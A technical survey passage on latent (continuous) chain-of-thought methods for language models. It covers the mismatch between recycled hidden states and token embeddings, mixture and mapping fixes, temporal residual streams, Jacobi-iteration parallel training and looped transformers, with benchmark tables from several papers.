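In the failed run with five latents, the latent thoughts had moved away from the model's token embeddings. But even in a successful run, latent thoughts are unusual inputs for the first layer, which received only token embeddings during pretraining. Coconut feeds it the last hidden state, which pretraining shaped to predict the next token.

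No later position attends to the last layer's output, so that state affects the pretraining loss only through the output matrix $W$. If $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for token $i$, gradient descent pushes the state in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{t-1}} = w_{x_t} - \sum_i P(i)\,w_i$$

The next-token loss pushes the output state $h_{t-1}$ towards the output matrix's row for the correct next token, $x_t$, and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The loss does not compare $h_{t-1}$ with $e(x_t)$, the embedding that would normally enter the network next.

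### Scale and direction

A network's output states are much longer vectors than its input embeddings. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) measured an average length of about 45 for the last hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B and about 3 for its token embeddings. *Fill the GAP* (2026) found that a multimodal model's final states were about 290 times as long as its text embeddings at text positions and 4.7 times as long as its image embeddings at image positions.

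The final normalisation layer that Hao and colleagues rely on limits the length of Coconut's states, but to a value unrelated to the embeddings. The usual kind, RMSNorm, rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a root mean square of 1, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Qwen3-1.7B's states have 2,048 coordinates, so with gains near 1 their length is $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, which matches the measured length.

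Each layer normalises its input again before processing it, so lengthening the input doesn't change what the first layer computes. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector, so the longer that vector is, the less the output changes its direction. For example, an output of length 3 at right angles to the input turns an embedding of length 3 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 45 by less than 4 degrees. The early layers therefore hardly alter a raw thought.

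Simple rescaling solves this part of the problem. *Fill the GAP* describes a calibration that shrinks latents at inference to the usual length of an image embedding, with no extra training. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025), a model that reasons entirely in vectors and uses a second network to produce the text, scales every output to length 1 before feeding it back.

However, a scaling factor can't change a vector's direction. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared the last hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with each model's token embeddings. In two-dimensional PCA plots, the hidden states and embeddings formed clearly separate clouds, with different means and variances. Two standard measures of the distance between the distributions were also large. Both measures depend on vector length as well as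 direction, so on their own they don't show how much of the gap would remain after rescaling.

### Shared and separate matrices

Some models use the same matrix for input and output, so $w_i$ is also the embedding of token $i$. In these "tied" models, the gradient above pulls each state towards the embedding of the correct next token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that feeding the state back into such a model therefore approximates ordinary decoding. Ordinary decoding replaces the state with the best-matching embedding, that of the highest-scoring token, while Coconut feeds back the state itself.

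The approximation is accurate only if the state lies near that embedding. Qwen3-1.7B uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings (tying), but an output state of length 45 is still at least 42 away from any token embedding of length 3. Tying therefore helps with direction but does not remove the difference in length.

Untied models learn the input and output embedding matrices independently. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in several such models and found them largely orthogonal. A state that points in the direction of the output vector for the token "24" therefore has almost no component along the input embedding for "24", whatever the state's length.

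*Latent Thoughts Tuning* trained models of both kinds on GSM8K's training problems and averaged their accuracy over four sets of maths problems:

| Model | Matrices | Written reasoning | Coconut | Latent Thoughts Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tied | 29.9% | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tied | 50.5% | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untied | 61.7% | 41.5% | 68.8% |

Coconut almost matched written reasoning on the 3B model but fell 20 points behind it on the 8B model, where Coconut also scored lower than on the 3B. The 8B model's untied input and output embedding matrices could explain the drop, although the model is also larger and comes from an earlier release. Most published results for Coconut come from GPT-2 and the small Llama 3.2 models, which all have tied matrices, so these results may make the method look more robust than it is.

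### Mapping states to embeddings

A matrix may be able to turn output vectors into input vectors even when the two are orthogonal. LatentMAS, a method that lets several language-model agents share latent thoughts, calculates one without any training. *SkillMem* (2026) gives the formula, in which $h$ is a row vector:

$$\tilde e = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}\,W_{\text{in}}$$

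$W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ hold the output and input vectors of every token, and the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, so $W_a$ is the least-squares map from each token's output vector to its input embedding. There are far more tokens than coordinates, so one matrix can't map them all exactly, and *SkillMem* allows for a remaining error. In a tied model, where the input and output vectors are the same, $W_a$ is normally the identity matrix and leaves the state unchanged, including its length.

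*LaTER* (2026) applies this mapping to strong reasoning models, again without training. The models take several latent steps, keep them in the attention cache, and then write out the rest of their reasoning in fewer tokens than usual. Pretrained layers can apparently make some use of vectors that don't correspond to any single token.

CODI instead learns to map output states to input embeddings, using a small network between one thought and the next. Removing that network hurt GPT-2 only slightly, but GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. In the SIM-CoT experiments, CODI did about as well on the 8B Llama, where these matrices are separate, as on the 3B Llama, where they are shared, with no sign of the drop seen with Coconut. CODI's matching loss may partly explain this difference, since Coconut has neither the loss nor the network.

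### Building thoughts from token embeddings

Deng and colleagues avoid feeding the state back at all. Their method, Latent-SFT, uses the state to compute a probability for every token and feeds back the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e_i, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(W h / \tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so $z$ lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

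In support of this restriction, they show that a small share of directions accounts for most of the variation in the embedding matrices of several models. But their formal definition requires only a linear combination of embeddings. This excludes little or nothing, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so the embeddings can usually span the whole space. The restriction comes from the softmax, which allows only weighted averages of the embeddings.

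They then tested Latent-SFT with raw hidden states in place of the mixtures:

| Model and test | Mixtures | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, two tokens per thought | 52.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, four tokens per thought | 46.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 79.8% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 19.2% | 7.8% |

A drop of 10 to 12 points on every test is strong evidence that mixtures work better than raw states within this method, but the set-up may exaggerate their advantage. Training froze the vocabulary matrices and made only low-rank updates to the other weights, which limits how far the early layers can adapt to unfamiliar inputs. The mixture weights $\alpha$ also serve as training targets for the thoughts, and the paper doesn't specify what targets the raw-state version used, so some of the difference could come from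 better supervision.

Mixtures can also throw away what makes a continuous thought attractive. If the model gives 15 a probability of 0.99, the mixture is almost exactly the embedding of 15, and the next input holds little more than a written token would. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* therefore blends the mixture with a hidden state from a chosen layer $I$:

$$z = \gamma\,h^{(I)} + (1-\gamma)\sum_i P(i)\,e_i$$

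The blend is at most $\gamma$ times as far from the convex hull as the hidden state was. This bound is weak when the hidden state starts far from the hull. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a state 42 units away could end up 21 units away, which is seven times the length of an embedding in Qwen3-1.7B. Using hidden states alone instead of the blend lowered the score by 23.5 points on the untied 8B model and 8.0 points on the tied 3B model. This fits the paper's calculation that states further from the embeddings should get less weight. A small adapter for the 8B model added another 1.5 points.

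### Taking the state from another layer

The last hidden state may be a poor choice for reasons other than its distance from the embeddings. In latent feedback, the next position already receives the written token, so a state specialised for predicting that token may add less than one from a layer still processing the context. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Latent Feedback* with two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks. They projected the output of one block (an attention step and the feed-forward step after it) and added it to the next token's embedding. They varied only the source block, keeping model size, computation, starting checkpoint and data order the same.

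In both models, feedback from a deep intermediate block worked best. Compared with feedback from the final block, loss was 0.0044 nats lower in the 1.6B model, which has 8 blocks, and 0.0041 nats lower in the 2.6B model, which has 10. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Feedback from the shallowest blocks was clearly worse. In the 1.6B model, feedback from the final block had lowered loss by 0.0189 nats, so switching to the intermediate block increased the benefit by almost a quarter.

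Each point in this sweep comes from a single run. Xiong and colleagues treat 0.003 nats as the smallest difference worth acting on, and both results meet that threshold. Repeating a run from the same checkpoint on different hardware changed the loss by at most 0.0001. The position of the best block is less certain, because for the smaller model it is seventh in their chart but sixth in a table, with the same gain.

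The finding doesn't directly apply to Coconut, because no written token accompanies the thought. The state's prediction of the next token therefore isn't redundant, and it may be the most useful information in the state.

Xiong and colleagues' full design lets every sublayer (each attention or feed-forward step) read the previous position's outputs from its own depth upward. After training, the four nearest outputs received 64% to 73% of the attention, weighted by how much each sublayer used the feedback. A fixed average of those four kept 89% to 94% of the full design's reduction in loss. They suggest that outputs one or two blocks deeper contain more context but are still similar in scale to what the sublayer normally reads. Coconut instead feeds a state from the top of the network into the bottom, the largest possible jump in depth.

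### A separate stream for the carried state

The temporal residual of Cai and colleagues also lets every sublayer read from the previous position, but through a second residual stream, $B$, alongside the usual stream $A$. Each sublayer $f$ (counting its normalisation) takes the mix $u = r_A A + r_B B$ as its input and adds the result to both streams:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + f(u), \qquad B_{\text{new}} = B + s_B\,f(u)$$

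The read weights $r_A$ and $r_B$ and the write scale $s_B$ are single numbers, learned separately for each sublayer. Stream $A$ starts from the token embedding, and the output matrix reads only $A$. Stream $B$ starts from its own final value at the previous token:

$$B_0(t) = \phi\big(B_L(t-1)\big), \qquad B_0(1) = 0$$

Here $\phi$ is an RMSNorm whose gains are initialized so that the carried state has the same norm as a token embedding. The whole design adds 2,752 parameters to a 4.2-billion-parameter model.

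Training begins with $r_A = 1$, $r_B = 0$ and $s_B = 1$ everywhere. Then $u = A$, so each sublayer receives exactly the input it had in the pretrained model and gives the same output. Stream $B$ collects these outputs, but nothing reads it, and the model's predictions don't change whatever $B$ contains. The model can still learn to use it, because the gradient for a read weight,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_B} = \sum_t B(t)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u(t)}$$

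is generally not zero once $B$ holds something. The write scales and the gains of $\phi$ affect the loss only through $B$, so they receive no gradient until the read weights have moved.

To find out which parts matter, Cai and colleagues added different versions to a copy of Qwen3.5-4B-Base and fine-tuned each on the same 0.5 billion tokens. The table gives the change in validation loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

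| Version | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Second stream, not carried between tokens | −0.0002 |
| State carried into the input of the existing stream | −0.0008 |
| Temporal residual | −0.0040 |
| Temporal residual, second stream in layers 8–23 only | −0.0031 |
| Temporal residual, carried state also added to stream $A$ | −0.0039 |
| Temporal residual with a learned matrix on the carried state | −0.0056 |

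The second stream alone gained nothing beyond the 0.0002 difference between two runs of the full design with different random seeds. Feeding the state into the existing stream gained a fifth as much as the full design, which later improved accuracy on competition maths. Starting safely from zero doesn't explain this gap, because the single-stream version's matrix also started at zero.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to competition with the token at the input, which a separate stream avoids. But the single-stream version also delivers the state at only one place, whereas the temporal residual lets all 64 sublayers read it. In the fifth row, adding the carried state to stream $A$ as well should have brought the competition back, yet the loss barely changed. This suggests that the wider access may matter more. The ablation doesn't include a version that feeds the state to every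 sublayer without giving it a separate stream.

Normalisation was essential. Without $\phi$, the loss was the same when the state had been fed back once, but about 0.065 nats higher after seven rounds of feedback. That increase is far larger than the improvement from the design. In the single-stream version, a carried state that wasn't scaled to match the embeddings grew larger than them within five training steps, and training diverged.

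The learned weights also support taking the state from a layer below the top one. In the fully trained model, the read weight peaked at layer 15 of 32 and the write scale peaked at layer 16. The sublayers from layer 20 upward wrote almost nothing to the carried stream.

### A consequence of pretraining on tokens

Coconut shares this mismatch with any model whose layers were pretrained without feedback, because their pretraining included no recycled states. Cai and colleagues' single-stream version gained little even though it kept the token embedding and learned a matrix for the state. Whether the state helps at all can depend on how it enters the network. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the final state with outputs from every depth, the loss rose by 0.0062 nats if the outputs entered through a gate at the input, but fell by 0.0061 nats if each sublayer received them directly.

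The mismatch does not explain every poor result with raw states either. SIM-CoT's decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B by nine points without changing how the thoughts entered the network. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* treats the failure it guards against as specific to its own task, where every thought must also produce scores for product codes through the output matrix. It notes that methods for maths and logic feed back raw states and rely on careful stabilisation during training.

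Training with feedback from the start could adapt the early layers to recycled states, and Cai and colleagues say their comparison doesn't address that case. In latent feedback, however, the final state has to both predict the next token and inform the next position, and more training wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict between these functions. When Xiong and colleagues introduced feedback for the last quarter of pretraining, the final block was still not the best source of states to feed back. Reading from a middle layer or carrying a separate stream eases the conflict because the model can pass on a different vector from the one it uses to predict the token.

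## Sequential training passes and ways to make them parallel

The network can't start on the next position until it has computed the recycled state, whichever layer that state comes from. Teacher forcing avoids this wait for written text because the tokens are known in advance, but continuous thoughts can't be prepared in advance because every weight update changes them.

### Counting passes and activations

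Coconut runs $n+1$ passes for $n$ thoughts and then backpropagates through all of them in reverse. Suppose the question and the opening marker fill 100 positions, the closing marker and the answer fill 50, and the model has 16 layers. To compute gradients, the program has to keep the activations (intermediate results) of every layer at every position it processed. The table counts one layer's activations at one position as one unit of storage:

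| | 6 thoughts | 1,000 thoughts | 1,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 7 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Layers that run one after another | 112 | 16,016 | 16 |
| Activations stored, with a cache | 2,496 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| Activations stored, without a cache | 12,336 | 9,610,400 | 18,400 |

The attention cache lets each new pass process only the latest thought instead of starting again from the question. With the cache, 1,000 thoughts need about as much storage and arithmetic as 1,000 written tokens, but they can't be processed in parallel as written tokens can. Of the 1,001 passes, 999 process a single position per example. In each of these, the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with them.

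In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet built recycled vectors, or "neuralese", into their frontier models. They guessed that this was because the performance gain was small relative to the loss of training efficiency, since a model that can't predict many tokens in parallel makes poor use of its GPUs. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the passage.

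Yerram and colleagues found that, with six thoughts, a CODI training step took about twice as long as a step of C-MTP, their own method, which processes all positions at once. They used Llama-3.2-1B on one H200 GPU with 16 examples per batch. The difference is smaller than CODI's six sequential passes might suggest because, with caching, the pass for a single thought takes little compute.

They call the factor of two a lower bound because the gap widens with larger models. Their other timings suggest that it narrows with larger batches. When they doubled the batch to 32 examples, the time for a C-MTP step almost doubled, from 343 to 630 milliseconds, while CODI's grew much less. CODI had been leaving part of the GPU idle, and the extra examples used some of that spare capacity.

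Larger batches don't make very long chains practical to train, though. If six thoughts add the time of one C-MTP step, 1,000 thoughts would add the time of roughly 170 C-MTP steps. Even 1,000 thoughts would be a short chain compared with written reasoning. The standard model that Cai and colleagues used for comparison generated an average of 17,400 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

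### Preparing the inputs from written traces

The wait disappears if the inputs don't depend on the model's own output. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, build them from the written solution. In the imitation stage of their method, CoLaR, each training step draws a compression factor $c$ at random, cuts the reasoning into groups of $c$ tokens and combines the embeddings in each group:

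$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{j=1}^{c} e\big(w_{(i-1)c+j}\big)$$

The sum of $c$ uncorrelated embeddings has $c$ times the variance of a single embedding, so dividing by $\sqrt{c}$ restores the usual scale. A plain average would make the inputs too small, although Yerram and colleagues found that this made no difference in their experiments.

The program now knows every $z_i$ before training on the example begins, and one pass covers the question, the compressed reasoning and the answer. CoLaR adds two losses. For the first, the model predicts the answer tokens and, at each compressed position, one token drawn at random from the next group. Over many updates, its probabilities come to cover all the tokens in the group. For the second, a small network called the latent head predicts a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for the next compressed embedding. The loss for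 each coordinate is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{(z_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \log\hat\sigma_i$$

(Tan and colleagues print $\hat\sigma_i$ instead of its square in the denominator, presumably by mistake.) At inference, the model draws a vector from this distribution, feeds it back, and repeats this until its ordinary output predicts the end of the reasoning. Because the draws are random, the model can produce different attempts for CoLaR's later reinforcement stage to compare.

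Tan and colleagues found that this loss underfits simple problems, and they offer an alternative that combines squared error with a reward for spread. Leaving out constants and averaging over the random noise, it comes to

$$(\hat\mu_i - z_i)^2 + \hat\sigma_i^2 - \alpha\log\hat\sigma_i$$

The last two terms of the alternative loss reach their minimum at $\hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\alpha/2}$, however accurate the prediction is, so training pushes the spread towards a fixed value that the researcher sets through $\alpha$. Under the Gaussian loss, the spread reflects uncertainty because it grows with the model's typical error.

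C-MTP, short for continuous chain of thought via multi-token prediction, drops the Gaussian. It fixes the number of tokens per thought, $s$, and uses their average embedding as the input. From the hidden state at each thought, a two-layer network produces $s$ vectors, and the output matrix turns each into a distribution over tokens. If $C_i$ is the group of tokens behind thought $i$ and there are $r$ groups, the loss on the reasoning is

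$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{w \in C_i}\log P(w \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

Training starts from a model that has already learned to write its reasoning, and adds the usual loss on the answer and CODI's matching loss. Removing the matching loss lowered accuracy on GSM8K only slightly with two tokens per thought, from 53.3% to 52.1%, but more with four, from 40.7% to 36.6%.

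For the egg problem and $s = 2$, the groups are

4 \*, 6 =, 24 24, − 9, = 15, 15 \*, 2 =, 30

All eight averages can be computed directly from the dataset, so the model reads them in one pass. It learns, for example, to predict both copies of 24 from its state after "6 =". Training converged in about five epochs, compared with about 50 for CoLaR.

### What the parallel step gives up

At inference, the model samples $s$ tokens, averages their embeddings and feeds the result back, because it has no written solution to average. A wrong token therefore affects everything after it. Yerram and colleagues checked the equations in C-MTP's output and found that most were valid early in the solution but fewer were valid towards the end, especially with four tokens per thought. They attribute this to teacher forcing, which trains the model on correct inputs that it won't have at inference.

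Teacher forcing can't be the whole explanation, because models that write out their reasoning are also trained with it and also have to continue from their own mistakes. C-MTP has an additional problem because it draws all the tokens in a group independently from the same hidden state. In the crossword problem, Carmen's solution can begin with 3\*10 or 8\*5. If the model gives both the same probability and draws three tokens at once, half of its attempts will begin with 3\*5 or 8\*10. Some of the errors that Yerram and colleagues list seem to come from this, such as 3\*2=6.67 and 3\*3=99, where an extra token follows a correct digit. Longer groups did little harm on CommonsenseQA, where the reasoning consists of sentences and few tokens need to be exact.

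C-MTP also loses much of the appeal of continuous thoughts, because the next input depends only on the tokens the model sampled, and no hidden state is fed back into the first layer. Each step passes on a few tokens instead of one, so C-MTP is closer to compressed writing than to Coconut. CoLaR does feed back a vector that isn't tied to sampled tokens, but it trains that vector to match a sum of token embeddings.

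The speed-up was also measured on a version of C-MTP that was less accurate than CODI. This version used four tokens per thought and scored 40.7% on GSM8K after training on the full dataset, while CODI scored 53.0%. The version with two tokens per thought matched CODI, but it used about 12 thoughts per problem instead of six, and Yerram and colleagues didn't time it. When they fixed the training time and gave C-MTP twice as many examples, the four-token version beat CODI at every budget they tried. This result makes parallel training attractive when time or data is short, but it doesn't show that C-MTP keeps its lead once both methods have plenty of data.

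C-MTP also did better than CODI on kinds of problems missing from the training data. Yerram and colleagues reduced each solution in GSM8k-Aug to a template, such as "multiply two numbers, then multiply the result by a third", and left some templates out of training. On the omitted templates with three steps, C-MTP scored 42.9% and CODI 27.1%. Yerram and colleagues suggest that sequential training overfits to familiar templates. However, C-MTP's loss also covers every token of the written steps, and this closer supervision could also explain the advantage.

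Sequential training lets a model run on its own thoughts during training, exactly as it does at inference, which precomputed inputs don't allow. CODI trains this way and has to fit the whole solution into six thoughts. Yerram and colleagues credit this for CODI's advantage over C-MTP on solutions written in sentences.

### All positions at once, several times over

A method from numerical mathematics keeps the recycled states but computes them in parallel. With the question held fixed, each thought is a function of the earlier ones, $s_i = G_i(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$. A Jacobi pass starts from a guess for every thought and updates them all together, using only the previous pass's values:

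$$z_i^{(k+1)} = G_i\big(z_1^{(k)}, \dots, z_{i-1}^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose Ana saves a third of her egg money, which adds a fourth step. The four thoughts should hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs bought, 24 − 9 = 15 eggs sold, 15 × 2 = 30 dollars earned and 30 ÷ 3 = 10 dollars saved. If every guess starts at zero, the passes give:

| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
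| Pass 1 | **24** | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass 2 | **24** | **15** | −18 | 0 |
| Pass 3 | **24** | **15** | **30** | −6 |
| Pass 4 | **24** | **15** | **30** | **10** |

The numbers in bold are exact. The first thought depends only on the question, so one pass computes it correctly. Once the first $k$ thoughts are correct, the next thought depends only on correct values, so the following pass computes it correctly too. *MIRAGE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for latent thoughts, and *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) gives the general result that $T$ passes always suffice for $T$ steps.

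Jacobi passes save time only if the program can stop before running all of them and the remaining errors are harmless. For 1,000 thoughts, running every pass would require the network to process 1,000 positions 1,000 times, a million in total, while the sequential method with a cache processes each position once.

Yang and colleagues also derive how large those errors are. If $\delta^{(k)}$ is the vector of errors after pass $k$ and the matrix $A$ holds the derivatives of each thought with respect to the earlier ones, then for small errors

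$$\delta^{(K)} \approx A^K \delta^{(0)}$$

In a chain where each thought depends only on the one before, suppose a small change in one thought changes the next by $a$ times as much. After $K$ passes, the error beyond position $K$ is then about $|a|^K$ times an initial error. If $a = 0.1$, six passes reduce it to a millionth. If $a = 1$, it doesn't shrink, and the exact values advance only one position per pass.

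*Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* accordingly finds the least benefit in computations that resemble such a chain, and more benefit in those where long connections skip over intermediate steps. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains the weakness by showing that, for a chain, Jacobi iteration is a crude form of Newton's method that sets the derivative of each step to zero. The full method uses those derivatives to pass a correction along the whole sequence in a single iteration. But for a state with 2,560 coordinates, each derivative is a matrix of about 6.6 million numbers.

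Written tokens are hard to compute in parallel because a token, unlike a vector, can't be close enough to be useful before it is exact. *XPress* (2026) notes that when a program generates text by Jacobi iteration from an uninformed first guess, a pass rarely settles more than one token.

### Three passes for nine thoughts

Yang and colleagues applied this to an agent that operates a phone from screenshots, a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. It first learned to write down what it saw, why it would act and what would happen next. They then replaced this text with nine latent thoughts and updated all nine in three Jacobi passes. The early passes run without gradients, and the last pass treats their results as fixed inputs. Success rates on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld were:

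| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actions only, no reasoning | 31.0% |
| Written reasoning | 52.6% |
| Nine thoughts, computed in sequence | 50.9% |
| Nine thoughts, three Jacobi passes | 48.2% |
| The same, with a loss for predicting the next screen | 52.6% |

The approximation lowered the score by 2.7 points, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. The last row isn't a fair comparison with the sequential method, because that method had no next-screen loss and might have improved with one.

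The number of passes had a larger effect in a model with 8 billion parameters and six thoughts, where going from two passes to three raised the success rate from 46.6% to 57.8%. But exact thoughts weren't enough. With three thoughts and three passes, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 32.8% of tasks, even though the theorem guarantees that all three thoughts matched the sequential result. Having nine thoughts seems to have helped that model more than making each thought exact.

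*Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (Wu et al., 2025) brought the technique to language models, and KaVa uses it too. After KaVa's three passes, only the first three of its 24 thoughts are guaranteed to match what a sequential chain would produce. If a model also uses three passes when it answers questions, it computes its thoughts the same way as in training. But the 24 thoughts then add the serial depth of about three passes instead of 24, because the model revises them together rather than computing them one after another.

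### Two passes in feedback transformers

Exact training with latent feedback would take 16,384 passes for one of Cai and colleagues' 16,384-token sequences. The Feedback Transformer, an early design from 2020 in which each layer reads a memory of all layers at earlier positions, had to be trained sequentially.

Xiong and colleagues train with two passes, the second of which reads the outputs that the first computed at the previous position. The full-bandwidth transformer and ByteDance's Recycler also use successive Jacobi passes in training. Recycler adds a projection of the previous final state to the next token's embedding. P2N limits the repeated updates to a middle group of layers. Generation still takes one pass per token in all of these designs, because the model has already processed the previous token and can keep its states. In Xiong and colleagues' design, feedback adds only about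 1.1% to the arithmetic of generation.

Xiong and colleagues use feedback only in the last quarter of pretraining, so the second pass raises total compute by about a quarter, if two passes take twice as much compute as one. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model reached a loss for which the ordinary design would have needed 1.38 times as many tokens. On this rough count, the feedback saves more compute than the extra pass adds, but the margin is modest.

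Training with only two passes never exposes the model to the kind of state it receives during generation. In the second pass, each token receives a state that the network computed without feedback. During generation, each token receives a state that depends on earlier feedback, in a chain that goes back to the first token.

### The recipe with the lowest loss

Cai and colleagues measured how much this mismatch matters for the temporal residual. In their training, the first pass starts with nothing carried over, each later pass reads the states from the pass before, and the loss covers only the last pass. Generation runs the exact recurrence, which is the limit of many passes. They compared eight fine-tuning runs on 2 billion tokens each, made up of six recipes, two of which they repeated with a second random seed. Accuracy covers 100 competition problems with 16 attempts each, and the losses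 for the repeated recipes are from the first seed:

| Passes | Passes with gradients | Lowest loss at any pass count | Loss at eight passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5569 | 0.5767 | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3, mixed | all | 0.5573 | 0.5610 | 73.5%, 72.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.5577 | 0.5617 | 71.6% |
| 4 | last 2 | 0.5584 | 0.5590 | 74.9% |
| 6 | last 2 | 0.5587 | 0.5588 | 76.1%, 75.5% |
| 8 | last 2 | 0.5587 | 0.5588 | 75.8% |

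The model trained with two passes had the lowest loss, but its accuracy was no better than the 67.9% of a standard model without feedback. Its loss was low only when Cai and colleagues also evaluated it with two passes. With eight passes, which is close to how the model runs in use, its loss rose by 0.02 nats, about ten times the spread between the best and worst recipes in the "lowest loss" column. Across the eight runs, models with a lower minimum loss tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of 0.89 between loss and accuracy), while models with a lower loss at eight passes tended to have higher accuracy (−0.91). These correlations come from only six distinct recipes, and a single run's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, but the two-pass model is less accurate than the best recipe by far more than that.

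Adding passes alone didn't solve the problem. With gradients through all six passes, the model did worse when it ran either fewer or more than six. Cai and colleagues suggest that full gradients let the passes adapt to one another. Training can shape the first pass to suit the second and the second to suit the third, which produces a procedure that works well for six passes but has no use for a seventh. When only the last two passes carry gradients, the first four just supply realistic states, and the weights learn to improve any state they receive. A model that has learned this can continue for any number of tokens.

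They present this as a plausible explanation but don't test it directly. In a smaller study with 0.5 billion tokens, six passes scored 71.3% with full gradients and 71.5% with gradients through only the last two, and the loss stayed flat in both cases. This complicates the explanation slightly. If the passes do adapt to one another, the harm appears only with longer training.

Cutting the gradient also reduces the compute needed for training. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so if a forward pass takes one unit per token, ordinary training takes three. Six forward passes and two backward passes take ten units, or 3.3 times as much as ordinary training, while six of each would take six times as much. Cai and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2.9 for the first option, and their throughput figures imply about 5.8 for the second. The program also has to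 store activations for only two passes instead of six.

### How long a chain a few passes can replace

After $K$ passes through a model with $L$ layers, no state has gone through more than $K \times L$ layers. For Cai and colleagues' 32-layer model, six passes give at most 192, whereas generating 1,000 tokens can chain together 32,000. A loss measured after six passes therefore can't reflect the result of a computation that needs more than 192 layers in sequence. Gradients flow back through only the last two passes, and so across only one transfer of state between tokens. The model therefore gets no direct training signal for what a state contributes ten tokens later.

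This matters little when the text already contains the intermediate results. In latent feedback, the token 24 is present in every pass, whether or not the earlier states are accurate, so an error in a state can fade as the model processes more tokens. Under the six-pass recipe, Cai and colleagues' loss changed by only 0.0001 between three and eight passes. That could be because predicting ordinary text rarely requires a long hidden chain, or because the model never learned to use one, since its gradients stopped after a single transfer.

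Running only a few passes works poorly when each step needs the exact result of the previous one and no text records that result. In Gatmiry and colleagues' parity task, each thought holds the product of the numbers so far. Changing the sign of one thought flips the sign of every later one, so an error does not shrink along the chain, and $K$ passes correct only $K$ thoughts. Getting a correct result after 1,000 such steps therefore takes 1,000 passes, and computing the thoughts in sequence would be better.

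An experiment with filler tokens shows that a model can gain some accuracy from running for more sequential steps than the number of passes used in training. Cai and colleagues replaced 25% to 90% of each written solution with a meaningless token and trained a variant of the temporal residual with eight passes, two of them with gradients. The model then had to answer after a run of fillers, without writing out any reasoning. Across six benchmarks, accuracy didn't improve with up to 16 fillers, but it rose by 1.5 points with 64, by 7.1 with 256 and by 10.3 with 1,024. Setting the carried state to zero removed the gain.

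The recurrence therefore stayed useful over chains more than 100 times as long as the number of training passes. But the model may have been refining one estimate a little at a time rather than carrying out a thousand dependent steps. Early errors fade in that kind of refinement, and a model can learn it from a few passes. On GSM8K, this model's score rose from 21% to 40% with 1,024 fillers, while the main temporal residual model, which could write out its reasoning, scored 95%.

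## Adding recurrence to a trained model or pretraining with it

The model in the filler test started as an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Cai and colleagues added recurrence after pretraining and trained the model on 5 billion more tokens. Such a retrofit keeps what the model learned in pretraining, but the layers have to learn to use a recurrent state they weren't trained on. A model pretrained with recurrence can build its representations around that state from the first update, but the developer has to run the recurrence over far more tokens and may discover a fault only at full scale.

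### Looping the same layers from the start

Looped transformers keep ordinary next-token targets and parallel training, but they still have to learn to use their loops.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors $e$, a block $R$ of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers make the prediction. The repeated part is

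$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

where $s_0$ is random noise. The block receives $e$ again in every loop, which keeps the result tied to the text and not to the random start. Training draws the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, and sends gradients through the last eight only. At 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

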